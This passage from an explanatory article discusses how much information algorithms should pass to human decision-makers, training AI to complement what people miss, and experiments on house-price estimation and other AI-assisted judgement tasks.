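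The less informative algorithm moves 40 of the high-risk reports into the lower group, which raises that group's rating to 30%. A worrying impression now raises the probability to 63%, so the worker investigates. If the worker shared the agency's 30% cutoff, the most informative algorithm would be the best of the three, with 628 points.

Xu proves that passing a case to the employee is worthwhile only if the organisation would have made the same choice after seeing the employee's information, and that when the most informative algorithm is not the best, the best one reveals as much as possible about one state and withholds some information about the other. Requiring a human to make every decision can make some decisions worse, as can requiring the algorithm to be as accurate as possible.

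These results require the organisation to know the employee's cutoff and the quality of the employee's information. An organisation that guesses wrong could withhold useful information without any benefit. It no longer needs to withhold any if it can bring the employee's cutoff closer to its own.

### Training an AI on what people miss

Developers usually train an AI to be as accurate as possible on its own. A developer with joint records could instead train it to maximise V(F,D), the best payoff achievable by using its advice and the human's decision together. Advice that repeats what people already get right would add little to V(F,D). The unseen-cues format applied the same idea by leaving out evidence the clinician already had.

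This kind of training requires decisions made without the AI, and new ones stop being available once everyone uses it. A hospital could keep collecting them by asking clinicians to enter a provisional reading before they see the advice. It would also need to retrain the system as clinicians' habits changed, since an AI trained to target last year's mistakes may duplicate what clinicians have since learned to notice.

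There is little evidence that such an AI would improve decisions. The house-price experiment comes close to a test because it included a second AI model that used only the four features people could interpret. The researchers added noise to the inputs of the six-feature model so that both models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. They estimated that the six-feature model could reduce the error of an ideal reader of people's guesses by 4.6 percentage points, and the four-feature model by 2.0.

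| Display | Error reduction with six-feature model | Error reduction with four-feature model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 points | 6.33 points |
| With SHAP | 5.88 points | 6.22 points |
| With SHAP and highlights | 6.94 points | 5.31 points |

Across all three displays, the six-feature model helped by 6.24 points and the four-feature model by 5.96, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.555). The six-feature model, which had more information to add, was clearly better only when highlights showed people where that extra information came from. Part of that advantage came about because people using the four-feature model did worse with highlights than without them.

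Both models reduced people's errors by more than the estimated value of the new information the models provided. This is possible because the estimate measures what that information adds to the best possible use of people's guesses, rather than to the guesses themselves. Much of the benefit probably came from correcting how people turned familiar features into a price, which either model could do.

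Guo and colleagues also compared four tasks from an existing dataset of AI-assisted judgements. The AI's estimated marginal value was highest for classifying art, followed by detecting sarcasm, guessing incomes from census data and identifying cities. People's improvement followed the same order, except that they improved more on cities than on incomes. With only four tasks, this is weak support for choosing models by marginal value.

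Neither comparison involved an AI trained on human mistakes. A direct test would give two models the same inputs, train one to predict the outcome and the other to maximise the joint payoff, and compare the decisions people make with each.
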